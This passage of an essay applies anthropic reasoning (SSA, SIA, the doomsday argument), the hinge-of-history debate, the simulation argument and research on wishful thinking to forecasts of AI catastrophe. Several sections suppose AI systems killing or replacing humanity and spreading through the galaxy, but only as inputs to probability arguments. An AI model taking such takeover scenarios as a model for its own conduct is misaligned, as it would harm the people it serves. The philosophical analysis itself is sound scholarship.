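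A defender of SSA can object that counting recipients over 1,000 runs assumes what it is supposed to prove, because humanity has only one history. *How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) explains why this matters. Suppose a prison has one block of two cells and another of six, all occupied. A prisoner who learns he is in cell 2 should think it equally likely that he is in either block, since each has one cell with that number. Now suppose someone picks at random between an urn with balls numbered 1 to 2 and an urn with balls numbered 1 to 6, then draws ball 2. The chance that she picked the small urn is 3/4, because the chance of drawing ball 2 is 1/2 from the small urn and only 1/6 from the large one.

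The doomsday argument treats a person like the ball. It assumes that she was going to get a place in whichever history occurred, and that only her position in it was left to chance. Garisto finds that a doomsday effect requires assumptions he considers somewhat unreasonable, but he doesn't endorse SIA as a general rule. He calls it a "kludge factor" because it gives extra weight to large populations even in cases like the urn, where that is wrong.

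Neal offers an ordinary example in which the extra weight seems right. A sailor visits two ports and knows a woman in each who wants a child. He tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or with both. If only one, he will choose the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. His daughter knows all this but not the order of the ports. She was certain to be born if he had two children, but had only an even chance if he had one. She should therefore put the probability that she has a half-sibling at 2/3, and her mother would agree.

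Suppose she then finds that her port comes first. She would have been born either way, so her credence in a half-sibling should go back to 1/2. Under SSA alone, with only the sailor's children as her reference class, she would have started at 1/2 and would now put the chance that she is an only child at 2/3. This is the doomsday argument on a small scale, with finding the port listed first corresponding to discovering an early birth rank. Using all humans as the reference class removes the problem here, because one more child hardly changes the total, but it doesn't remove it in the doomsday argument, where the total itself is in question.

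### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom rejects SIA because of what it implies about cosmology. Suppose that two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies that there are ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA will favour the crowded universe by a trillion to one without any experiment. If physicists then obtain a result that is a million times more probable in the sparse universe, she will still favour the crowded one by a million to one, and will find it easier to believe that the physicists made a mistake or committed fraud.

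Neal thinks some of this confidence is justified. He compares theories that agree on the size of the universe but differ in how common inhabited planets are. He then imagines that a few intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star. The beings in our sun would exist whichever theory was true. If they discovered people on Earth, they would take it as evidence that inhabited planets are common, since otherwise their own star would probably have none. We would have the same information, so it would be strange for us to disagree.

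This defence doesn't work for theories that differ in the size of the universe itself. Neal admits that favouring the theory with the larger universe seems unreasonable to most people. But he doubts that anyone has a sound basis for calling such theories equally likely to begin with, so he draws no firm conclusion from the case.

SIA also fits awkwardly with the absence of any sign of other civilisations, because, as *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out, someone who accepts SIA should expect a crowded universe. Something that suppresses observers, such as the destructive "infection" the paper models, could explain the absence.

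Neal finds a similar tension in his own approach. For someone like us to exist, intelligent life must arise easily enough to appear here, but another species must not have colonised the Earth first. That favours theories on which intelligent species are common but seldom spread, perhaps because interstellar travel is hard or because technological civilisations don't last. He draws a mildly pessimistic conclusion about our prospects, but stresses that it comes from astronomical observations, not birth ranks. It gives little reason to fear AI in particular, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through the galaxy would be no harder to notice than its makers would have been if they had spread.

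### Being early and having survived

A person's place in history shows both how much danger she has come through and how much of history may still lie ahead. A three-year example separates these two kinds of information. The annual risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, each equally likely at the outset. One observer lives in each year, and history ends after the third year unless extinction ends it sooner.

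Consider the observer in year one under SSA. If the risk is 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance that she is the only observer ever, a 1/4 chance that there are two, and a 1/4 chance that there are three. The probability that a randomly drawn observer would be the one in year one is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.708

If the risk is 1/10, the corresponding figure is

0.10 × 1 + 0.09 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.415

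Her credence in the higher risk is therefore 0.708 / (0.708 + 0.415), or 0.63. If she also accepts SIA, her credence stays at 0.50, because there is exactly one observer in year one whichever risk is correct.

| Year in which the observer lives | Credence in the higher risk, SSA alone | Credence in the higher risk, SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Three | 0.24 | 0.24 |

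Survival lowers the estimate under both rules, as the previous section argued it should, while an early position raises it only under SSA. The observer in year two has survived one danger and may face another, so both effects apply to her, and the effect of survival is larger in this case.

SSA and SIA agree about what survival shows in year three, when nobody can come later. They would also agree in year two, at 0.36, if no observers could follow. Whenever more observers might follow, SSA alone gives the higher risk, so the claim sometimes made that the two rules agree is not true in general. With AI, we are more like the observer in year one, because hardly any of the danger is behind us and the future may be very long. The choice of rule therefore makes a large difference.

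### Do AI systems count?

To apply SSA, a person must decide who belongs to her reference class. Neal asks whether it should include extinct species of the genus *Homo*, the great apes, or descendants with computers implanted in their brains. If such descendants don't count, our being early doesn't make a galaxy full of them less likely. He also imagines archaeologists finding that an extra 100 billion people once lived in ancient China. The short history would contain 200 billion people instead of 100 billion, and the odds against settling the galaxy would fall from 1,000-to-1 to 500-to-1. It is hard to see why the discovery should affect our chances of settling the galaxy.

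With AI, the choice can determine which catastrophe to expect. Suppose three futures seem equally likely on ordinary evidence. In the first, humans die out after 100 billion births and leave no successors. In the second, humans also die out after 100 billion births, but conscious AI systems replace them, and 100 trillion of these eventually exist. In the third, 100 trillion humans are eventually born.

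| Future | SSA, only humans count | SSA, conscious AI systems also count | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 50% | 99.8% | 33% |
| Replacement by conscious AI | 50% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Humans flourish | 0.05% | 0.1% | 33% |

The probability of an AI takeover falls from 50% to 0.1% when the reference class includes AI systems. Even a complete theory of machine consciousness wouldn't settle whether to include them, because someone could accept that a machine was conscious and still doubt that they should reason as if they might have been that machine.

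Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that this problem is only apparent. They keep the doomsday factor of 1/N and hold that the choice of class does not affect the conclusion, provided that the class is large enough for the question. A question about AI successors would then need a class that includes them. To show that widening the class does not change the conclusion, they add the rest of the genus *Homo*. The chance of being a particular person is then the *Homo sapiens* share of the wider class multiplied by 1/N, where N counts only *Homo sapiens*, so the original factor remains.

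But whether it still has the same effect depends on what one assumes about the human share of the wider class. Suppose that class contains a fixed number of animals, vastly greater than the number of humans in either history. More humans would then mean a proportionally larger human share, which would cancel the factor of 1/N almost exactly and remove the doomsday shift. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that such quantities usually depend on each other. They certainly would for AI, since the number of machines that ever exist may depend on whether humans survive to build them. Choosing a class therefore involves choosing a prior, and that choice still needs to be justified.

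### An argument that superintelligence will not come

Pereira applies similar reasoning to AI. He considers a machine that exceeds the cleverest human in intelligence by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that if we create one, many more will probably follow, and such conscious minds would account for most of the experience there ever is. It would then be surprising to find oneself human, so he concludes that we will probably not create such machines. He also thinks this makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is under 100 miles long makes it less likely to be over ten miles long.

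Animals are an obvious difficulty for him because they far outnumber us. If each conscious being counted equally, we should be surprised to be humans rather than, say, mice. He therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. Similarly, one might call water more typical of the Earth's surface than land because it covers more area, even though there are more countries than oceans. He admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to make up for our small numbers. The weighting looks like a device to make humans typical. Without it, his method would already fail, because it would lead us to expect to be one of the more numerous animals.

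The conclusion also doesn't follow under SIA, provided that SIA weights minds by size in the same way, because SIA then favours a future full of enormous minds by as much as being human counts against it. Neal made a similar point in 2006 about bacteria, which outnumber humans by about 10²¹ to one. Someone who uses SSA alone should treat not being a bacterium as overwhelming evidence that bacteria aren't intelligent. This is a bad reason to believe it, although there are excellent other reasons.

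Pereira considers two ways his premises could fail. Future computers might mostly run simulations of creatures like us, which he thinks unlikely because a simulated world must be simpler or slower than the one that contains it. Or superintelligent machines might not be conscious. He doubts this too, but it matters more for judging AI risk. If an unconscious AI killed everyone, human experience would still be typical, so his argument provides no evidence against that future.

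Even if every premise held, the result would be hard to use because it doesn't identify what would prevent superintelligence. Pereira concedes that he has found no particular obstacle, and that the reason might be that "we end up destroying ourselves", that superintelligence is harder to build than people imagine, or something else. Suppose someone thinks three futures are equally likely: superintelligence proves too difficult, humanity ends before building it, or conscious machines come to have 1,000 times as much experience as humans ever did. If the first two contain the same amount of human experience, Pereira's rule makes the third very unlikely and leaves the others at about 50% each. This person's credence that humanity ends before building superintelligence has therefore risen from 33% to about 50%, although a reader might have found the argument reassuring.

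### Two ways to keep the original forecast

Under Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, the woman considers only that someone exists with all her memories, including the memory of her birth rank. The chance that the 60 billionth human would have those memories is tiny, but it is the same whether 40 billion or nearly 100 trillion people come afterwards. The ratio is 1, so her credence in extinction doesn't change. Later AI systems make no difference for the same reason, so she doesn't have to decide whether they are observers.

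Brewer and colleagues object that this method brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a cell and starts with a prior spread evenly over many orders of magnitude for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that the chance is above 1 in 1,000. They therefore add the condition that Alice was selected from among all observers, which removes this result but restores the doomsday factor.

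Neal would reply that their addition also has strange consequences. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, and the only person on a remote island knew that she would be the last human to die, then by doomsday logic she should begin to suspect that historians have greatly exaggerated the number of people who ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept that she should shift in that direction, but say that her strong evidence about past populations would outweigh the shift. They add that under any statistical method a few unlucky people receive misleading data. This reasonably defends her conclusion, but gives no reason to prefer their rule to Neal's. They also describe the factor of 1/N as modest, and it is when evidence about N is strong. But we have no such evidence about the number of future people, and in Neal's example the factor is 1,000.

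Thomas, who later criticised the anthropic shadow, offers a different solution in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). In his example, there is a known 1/2 chance of early doom, with 100 billion people in all, and a 1/2 chance of late doom, with 100 quadrillion. A man learns that he is the 70 billionth person. According to the doomsday argument, his credence in early doom should start at 50%, and learning his rank should then raise the odds of early doom by a factor of a million. Thomas argues instead that the man should match his credence to the known chance once he knows who he is, so it should be 50% after he learns his rank. He uses the same principle in his case against the shadow.

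It follows that before learning his place in the order of births, he should have been what Thomas calls "ridiculously" confident in late doom, at odds of a million to one. This doesn't trouble Thomas, because a person who has no idea who he is or when he lives is in a very peculiar state, and we have no firm intuitions about what he should believe. Thomas gets the same pattern of credences as SIA without claiming that existing is special evidence.

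This solution applies most clearly where there are objective chances, as with a coin toss, but a forecast about AI is usually a judgement about which arguments are more plausible. Thomas suggests that such judgements normally take one's place in history for granted. If so, the doomsday argument gives no further reason to change them. Thomas also accepts an awkward consequence of his rule. If late doom meant a million exact copies of everyone who would exist under early doom, he would have to be extremely confident in late doom.

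### If one is unsure which rule is right

Suppose a woman puts the risk of extinction at 5% and has a 10% credence that SSA alone, with all humans as the reference class, is the correct rule. On that rule the risk would be 98%, and on the others it stays at 5%. Weighting these risks by her credences gives about 14%, so a 10% credence in that rule seems to nearly triple her forecast.

I̶t would be a mistake to adopt that figure.

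She has no better reason to use all humans as the class than to use many other classes, some of which support the opposite conclusion. Neal suggests counting intellectual communities instead of individuals. There were many in the past, but modern communications have merged them into one. A collapse of civilisation would split it up again, while a civilisation that settled the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain one community. If she counts communities, living in a single worldwide one is evidence that humans will settle the galaxy. Averaging over rules would give a result that depends entirely on which rules she includes, and philosophers have no agreed method for weighting them.

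She also made her 5% estimate knowing what year it is, how capable AI systems are and how many people have lived. If Thomas is right about such judgements, the estimate already reflects her place in history, and adjusting for it again would count it twice. The most defensible course is to keep the 5% estimate and admit that a disputed philosophical question might affect it.

Even someone who accepts the doomsday argument learns nothing from it about the cause of extinction. Suppose that AI accounts for three of the five percentage points and pandemics, wars and everything else for the other two. If all these disasters would end human history after the same number of births, the argument multiplies the odds of each, relative to survival, by 1,000. The total rises to 98%, but AI's share remains three-fifths. She would need separate evidence about AI and pandemics to judge which deserves more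 attention.

Someone who rejects the doomsday argument may still have to answer a related one. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines an argument that starts from how unlikely it seems that we are among the most important people who will ever exist. Mogensen argues that it avoids the crucial flaw in the original doomsday argument.

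## Is it suspicious to conclude that one lives in the decisive century?

Some people who worry about AI believe that this century will settle whether humanity has a future and what that future will be like. If they are right, and the future turns out to be long, people alive today have more influence over it than almost anyone who will ever live. Critics find this suspicious partly because being in such an influential position is so improbable, and partly because people in many other periods have believed the same of themselves. Each reason holds without the other, since the improbability would trouble even someone with no vanity, and people's tendency to overrate their own time would be a problem even if the future were short.

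### One century in a million

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous few centuries after which humanity would be safe. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tried to make this claim precise enough to assess. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly then, rather than investing them. Money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so altruists who care about the distant future should save it unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

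An earlier draft of his argument, which Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, quotes, counts in centuries. Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. The expected number of centuries to come is then at least

0.0001 × 10,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

If there are a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1 in a million. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about 111,000 times more probable if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't, and raising it to 50% would take evidence about a million times more probable.

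In the later version, MacAskill counts people instead. With 100 trillion people still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, and evidence would have to multiply the odds by roughly 10 million to raise that chance to 10%. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance multiplies the odds by about 3, and statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. The case for a coming superintelligence consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened, and MacAskill doubts that these arguments deserve much more weight than one good trial.

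Huge likelihood ratios are common. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards sees an order that had about a 1 in 10^68 chance of coming up, and she is right to believe what she sees. But if the cards came out in order, suit by suit, she should suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", meaning that some other reasonably plausible hypothesis would explain it much better. For someone who concludes that she lives at the hinge of history, the alternative hypothesis is that she has reasoned badly.

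If someone concludes that she lives in the decisive century, how far that should move her depends on how often she would reach the same conclusion wrongly. Suppose her way of thinking about history would lead her to call one in every hundred ordinary centuries decisive. Reaching that conclusion can then multiply the odds by at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. Feeling more certain doesn't justify a larger update unless she also makes fewer mistakes.

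### A hinge that humanity might not survive

Mogensen objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from the one Parfit and others make. They call this time the hinge because humanity may not survive it, but MacAskill's version of the claim includes a future in which humanity survives and settles the stars. Anyone who knew that version to be true would have no reason to work on preventing extinction this century.

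The obvious repair is to claim only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous. But this changes the prior, as Mogensen shows. If N is the number of centuries from now on, including ours, the prior should be the expected value of 1/N, and not 1 divided by the expected value of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there are a million. The expected value of N is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of 1 in 900,000. The correct figure is

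0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.10

Ours has about a 10% chance of being the most influential century left, mainly because it may be the only one left.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports some versions of the view that we live at the hinge of history more than others. Someone who fears extinction this century is not making an absurd claim about her own importance. If humanity survives, however, the chance that ours is the most influential century is still 1 in a million. Parfit held that if we survive the next few centuries, we will have come through the most important part of history, and that view still needs strong evidence.

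The same conflict appears in estimates of risk. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, considers someone who thinks that nuclear weapons alone bring a 0.1% risk of extinction per century. If every century were like that, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and practically no chance of lasting a million. She must stop expecting humanity to last that long, decide that the present risk is minute, or accept that this century is unusually dangerous. Shlegeris was answering the first version of MacAskill's argument, which has since changed, but anyone who hopes for a very long future still faces this choice. He would rather give up the expectation of a long future than conclude that the present risk is minute, because we know more about present dangers than about how long civilisation will last, and this seems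 right.

MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't depend on the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches summoned storms, knew of almost no threat to humanity's survival that anyone could reduce, and held moral views that most of us now deplore. We could do more good with his money than he could. If knowledge keeps improving, people after us will do more good with our money than we could.

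Mogensen points out that this argument requires us to be more influential than everyone before us, which is the kind of claim MacAskill treats as improbable in his first argument. He also thinks MacAskill examines the wrong trend. Suppose that a unit of money spent directly did 1 unit of good in one century, 2 in the next and 4 in the one after, and that a unit invested did as much good each time. Direct spending would have become steadily more valuable, but nobody would have any reason to save. MacAskill would need to show that investing has become more valuable relative to spending, but he compares only how much good people could do by spending in different centuries.

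### Should the prior favour early times?

A uniform prior treats the next century and the 900,000th as equally likely to be decisive. Toby Ord, who argues in *The Precipice* that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, proposed a prior that gives more weight to early people. MacAskill replies that its results depend heavily on the reference class, that it would have implied that the most influential people had very probably already lived, and that it treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives such as "funniest". The last objection is weak, because influence, unlike funniness, depends on what comes later. But MacAskill shows that being early is only a small advantage by itself, since the very first person has only about twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle of history.

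Shlegeris gives better reasons to expect early times to matter. When there were few people, a volcanic eruption could have killed them all. Once people have spread far enough through space, no single disaster can reach everyone. In between, they may invent both ways to destroy themselves and ways to make themselves safe, and much would depend on which they invented first. All of this would seem plausible to someone who didn't know when she lived.

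Shlegeris argues that being early at all is what should surprise us. If about a tenth of all the people born so far are alive today, then living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. He concludes that anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are influential should demand nearly as much evidence that we are early. Most people who expect a long future readily accept that we are early.

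### What an outsider could observe

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky writes that he was sceptical of such claims for years because they sounded so grand. He now thinks that AI could set off an explosion in productivity by 2100, after which our civilisation or its digital descendants might spread through the galaxy. A more conservative critic who expects this to take 500 years, or even 100,000, still places us at the very beginning of the galaxy's settlement, because the difference is too small to see on a chart of the galaxy's history. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of the possible obstacles above 50%, but he thinks that being nearly sure the expansion will never happen would take strange confidence about technology, human choices or extinction. Even extinction by AI would not necessarily make our time ordinary, because the AI might spread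 through the galaxy in our place.

Karnofsky shows that our era is unusual on almost any view, so "nobody lives at a special time" is a poor objection. But this doesn't establish that our century is special within the era. The conservative critic's 100,000 years contain 1,000 centuries, any of which might be decisive, and Karnofsky admits that her view lacks the same urgency for our generation.

Economic growth gives us a way to narrow the period down without flattering ourselves, because anyone can check it and a historian a million years from now would notice it in the record. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. MacAskill calculates that even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce, for every atom in the galaxy, 10^19 times as much as the whole world produces now. Growth this fast can therefore last for at most about 100 of the million centuries. He considers this the strongest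 argument for the other side. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a period of such growth, then each of those 100 centuries gets an average probability of 1 in 1,000, compared with a prior of 1 in a million.

The table shows how much this matters. Its last column gives the highest credence that a person's conclusion could justify if she would wrongly announce a decisive century one time in a hundred.

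| Prior that ours is the most influential century | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Credence after a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 9% |

The lower row is more reasonable because it uses what we know about our own time. Its 9% is an upper limit, and it holds only if she hasn't already used the growth rate as a reason for her conclusion. That figure doesn't justify calling this the decisive century, but it is too high to dismiss.

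Population identifies our time less clearly. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a person can contact almost anyone else instantly and any group controls a larger share of all resources than it could in a civilisation spread over many stars. MacAskill accepts that this should considerably raise our credence that we live in the decisive century, but he thinks people may stay mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years. The rate of population growth peaked in the 1960s, so the historian using it would pick our parents' generation instead of ours.

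The pace of AI would narrow the period to a few decades, since the historian could date the first machines that wrote essays and computer programs. But she would also know what those machines led to, and we don't. We know that AI is new and improving fast, but the claim that it will decide the future is a forecast. An observer in 1950 could have dated the first nuclear weapons just as exactly and made a similar forecast about them.

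Someone can forecast an AI catastrophe without deciding whether this century is the decisive one. She can, for example, give AI a 5% chance of killing everyone and have no opinion on whether some later century would have mattered more.

### The simulation inference

If it is so surprising to live this early in history, perhaps we only seem to. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like us; almost none of the survivors choose to run many; or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. According to Harris in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom's credence that we are in a simulation was about 20%.

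Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, expects simulators to be especially interested in civilisations that are almost ready to settle space, because so much depends on what happens then. If so, seeming to live at such a hinge of history is evidence of being simulated. Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 1% that she is simulated, and thinks a simulated person is ten times as likely as an unsimulated one to find herself in an apparently pivotal century. Her credence should then rise to about 9%. She shouldn't raise Bostrom's 20% in the same way, because his argument is already about people at our stage of history.

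Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, would not necessarily make this more likely.

What would this do to the stakes? A simulation of our period would probably stop long before anyone in it settled the galaxy, because simulating a galaxy-wide civilisation would take an enormous amount of computing power. A person with a 20% credence that she is simulated might therefore take 20% off the value she places on influencing the far future. Tomasik arrives at a far larger reduction. He compares the good done by an action aimed at the far future (L) with the good done by one aimed at the next century or two (S):

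L / S = T × D / (E/N + F)

E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term, and N is the amount that an average civilisation about to settle space will create. F is the share of N that goes into simulating planets at our stage. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a present one, and D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the future at all.

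Tomasik suggests 10^4 for T, 10^−3 for D and 10^−6 for F, and he thinks E/N may be below 10^−30. If E/N is 10^−30 and there are no simulations (F = 0), the far future matters 10^31 times as much as the near term. Including simulations at his value for F reduces this ratio by a factor of 10^24, but he still finds that the far future matters 10^7 times as much.

His figure for F is little more than a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If F were 10^−20, because simulations were rare or mostly continued into the far future, the ratio would be 10^21. He also assumes that simulated people are conscious.

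Tomasik's argument depends most on his premise that a person should think of herself as all her copies at once, simulated or not, because they will all make the same choice. Her short-term good deeds then happen in every simulation, while her efforts for the far future succeed only on the real Earth. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to simulations on the scale he describes and a 99% chance to no simulations. If she counts all her copies, the ratio of far-future to short-term impact is roughly 10^9. If she regards herself as one person who is either simulated or not, the ratio is 99% of the original 10^31. The simulation argument therefore changes the stakes enormously only for people who accept this premise, and many people who find Bostrom's argument convincing have no settled opinion on the premise. For everyone else, the value of the far future falls roughly in proportion to their credence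 that they are simulated. In either case, an AI catastrophe would be just as bad for people alive now.

### The habit of overrating one's own time

The sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" in 1974 for the belief that one's own period matters most. In *Chronocentrism*, Bellemare prefers the science journalist Tom Standage's definition, "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history". He finds the attitude in Francis Fukuyama's claim that history ends in liberal democracy, in Jeremy Rifkin's prediction of the end of work, and in religious believers who await the millennium.

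MacAskill's much older example is Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill attributes such judgements to salience, since we notice what is happening around us more easily than the distant past or the future. He adds that people who want more action on extinction risk, himself included, may overstate the case for it without realising. Li Si is an awkward example of error, though, because he exaggerated how rare his opportunity was but was right that it was important. Qin did unify China, and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, for some two thousand years.

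People who have known only gradual change may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real turning point because it sounds like something out of a history book. Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) compares AI with the printing press, which helped bring about both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion, and argues that most of us are psychologically unable to imagine living through "moving history" of that kind.

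Two scholars have compared beliefs about AI with millennial religion in more detail. Robert Geraci, in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, found that popular works by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others resemble Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Both look forward to a transformed world that people will enter in new and better bodies, though in the AI works they do so by copying their minds into machines. James Hughes, in a 2008 essay on millennial responses to catastrophic threats, warned that millennial thinking encourages utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalism and the belief that a chosen group has a special role. He also thought it could push people and institutions to act on real dangers.

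Geraci's comparison fits hopes about AI better than fears about it. The writers he studied mostly promised a kind of salvation, whereas a forecast that AI will kill everyone offers believers no reward. The resemblance also doesn't settle whether a forecast is true. Warnings of nuclear war fit the same apocalyptic pattern, even though the missiles are real.

The psychological objection does weaken one kind of evidence, the feeling that one's own century is decisive. If people in nearly every century have that feeling, it is no evidence either way. The objection doesn't affect the growth figures, which don't depend on how people feel about the present.

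The psychological argument bears on MacAskill's because a person prone to overrate her own time will more often conclude wrongly that it is decisive, and so can learn less from reaching that conclusion. She could estimate how prone she is by writing down criteria for a decisive century and applying them to the past. If the 1450s, the 1790s and 1945 also meet them, she will have some idea of how easy they are to meet.

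## Do hopes and fears change what people believe will happen?

Someone who wants her own century to be decisive may find reasons to think it is. If she dreads an AI catastrophe, she might also convince herself that it won't happen because that is a relief, or her dread might make it seem more likely than the evidence suggests. Psychologists and economists have found some evidence of both effects, but most of the effects on stated probabilities are small, and few of the experiments involve judgements similar to a forecast about AI.

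### What a comforting belief costs

People can't usually believe something just by deciding to. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) explain in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, drawing on work by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, that a person reaches the conclusion she wants only if she can construct a reasonable justification for it from the information she has. A man who hopes that AI is safe might accept a reassuring article after one reading and then search an alarming one for mistakes. Even if every mistake he finds is real, he will still end up with a biased view.

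Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, proposed a theory of how far this would go. People enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer while they expect bad ones, so a hopeful belief makes them happier at once. It also leads them to make worse decisions. In the model, a person's beliefs strike the balance that gives her the most happiness on average over her life, although she doesn't choose them consciously or know that they are biased. Suppose there is one period in which she waits and another in which she gets the result. Leaving out any discount for delay, her beliefs maximise

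W = ½ Ê[U] + ½ E[U]

where U is the utility of the result, Ê[U] is what she expects it to be given her beliefs, and E[U] is what it would be on average given the true probabilities. Both terms depend on what she does, and she acts on her beliefs.

Ana and Ben, the neighbours who can insure against a 10% risk of flooding for $500, illustrate this. Ana has so little to lose that she does best without a policy. If she persuades herself that the river will never flood, she still won't buy one, so the belief does her no harm and she sleeps better. Ben has $20,000 worth of equipment to lose, so he will buy the policy if he thinks the risk is above 2.5%. Believing that the risk is 3% does him no harm, but if he persuades himself that it is 2%, he will go without insurance and be $1,500 worse off on average. The model therefore implies that Ana will deceive herself more than Ben will.

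Most decisions are matters of degree, such as how much to save. A person with accurate beliefs is already making the best choice, and a slightly different choice is almost as good, so a little optimism costs hardly anything. A large error costs much more. In a simplified version, each percentage point by which she underestimates a danger is worth g to her in peace of mind, and underestimating it by d points costs her kd² through worse decisions. Her net gain, gd − kd², is greatest when

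d = g / 2k

If g is $10 and k is $1, a woman whose evidence supports a risk of 10% will believe that it is 5%. If her decisions made a tenth as much difference, k would be 10 cents and the formula would give a reduction of 50 points, so she would believe there was no risk. Brunnermeier and Parker's model allows a person to treat a possible event as impossible, but it doesn't allow her to believe she will win a lottery she has no ticket for.

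With AI catastrophe, most people are in much the same position as Ana. One citizen's opinion hardly affects whether it happens, and nobody sells insurance that would help after an extinction. Her belief may still affect how much she saves for retirement or whether she has children, so a mistake could do her some harm. An official who licenses AI systems has far more influence, but in the model, only harm that the believer feels herself restrains optimism. If the official's mistake would mostly harm other people, that harm may do little to correct her beliefs.

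In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people can become optimistic about opposite outcomes. In one of their examples, an investment has a 75% chance of doing well. Of the investors, 78% buy it and believe the chance is 82%, while the other 22% bet against it and believe the chance is 38%. They all start with the same preferences and wealth, and each ends up hopeful about their own bet. By the same reasoning, a person who would gain from bad news about AI could come to expect it.

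### Guesses and probabilities

People's predictions often match their wishes. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But their wishes may not have caused their predictions. Each group may have known more about its own candidate's strengths, or some voters may have backed the man they already expected to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied which outcome participants wanted and participants could not influence the result.

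Many of these experiments used packs of cards. In a 1951 study by Marks, children knew how many picture cards each pack contained and said whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw it if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Adults showed a weaker version of the same bias. Across 12 samples totalling 841 adults, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. At that ratio, if half the participants would predict an outcome they didn't want, about 69% would predict it if they wanted it.

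When researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a yes-or-no prediction, the average effect in games of chance was only 0.01 standard deviations, across nine samples with 286 people. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that someone who knows that half the cards have pictures can simply answer "50%", but if she has to say yes or no, the proportion favors neither answer and she can choose the one she hopes for. This is a reason to be more suspicious of a flat statement that AI will or won't destroy us than of a numerical estimate.

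People forecasting AI catastrophe have no known proportion to copy, however, so experiments on contests between people are more relevant. Across five of these experiments, 409 participants gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they wanted, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. If forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that would be a shift of 4 points. The results varied a great deal. In one experiment, people stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won a game, and the bias appeared only among those who had already seen the result of the first round. In another, participants were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy quiz categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music.

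Massey et al. (2011) described the idea that desire directly drives optimism as somewhat controversial. They also doubted that practice would eliminate such a bias, because experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones but also gives them material to justify the predictions they prefer.

Krizan and Windschitl think that forecasters may restrain their wishful thinking because the outcome could soon prove them wrong. This restraint works unevenly for extinction, because someone who predicts it by a certain date may live to be proved wrong, but nobody would survive to correct someone who wrongly ruled it out.

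### Wishful thinking under threat

Most earlier experiments offered people prizes. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) wondered whether threats would have a stronger effect. They showed 60 people in Amsterdam a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and asked whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect the shock, and the researchers paid for accuracy, so participants had an incentive to report what they had seen. They correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patches and 68.6% of the threatening ones.

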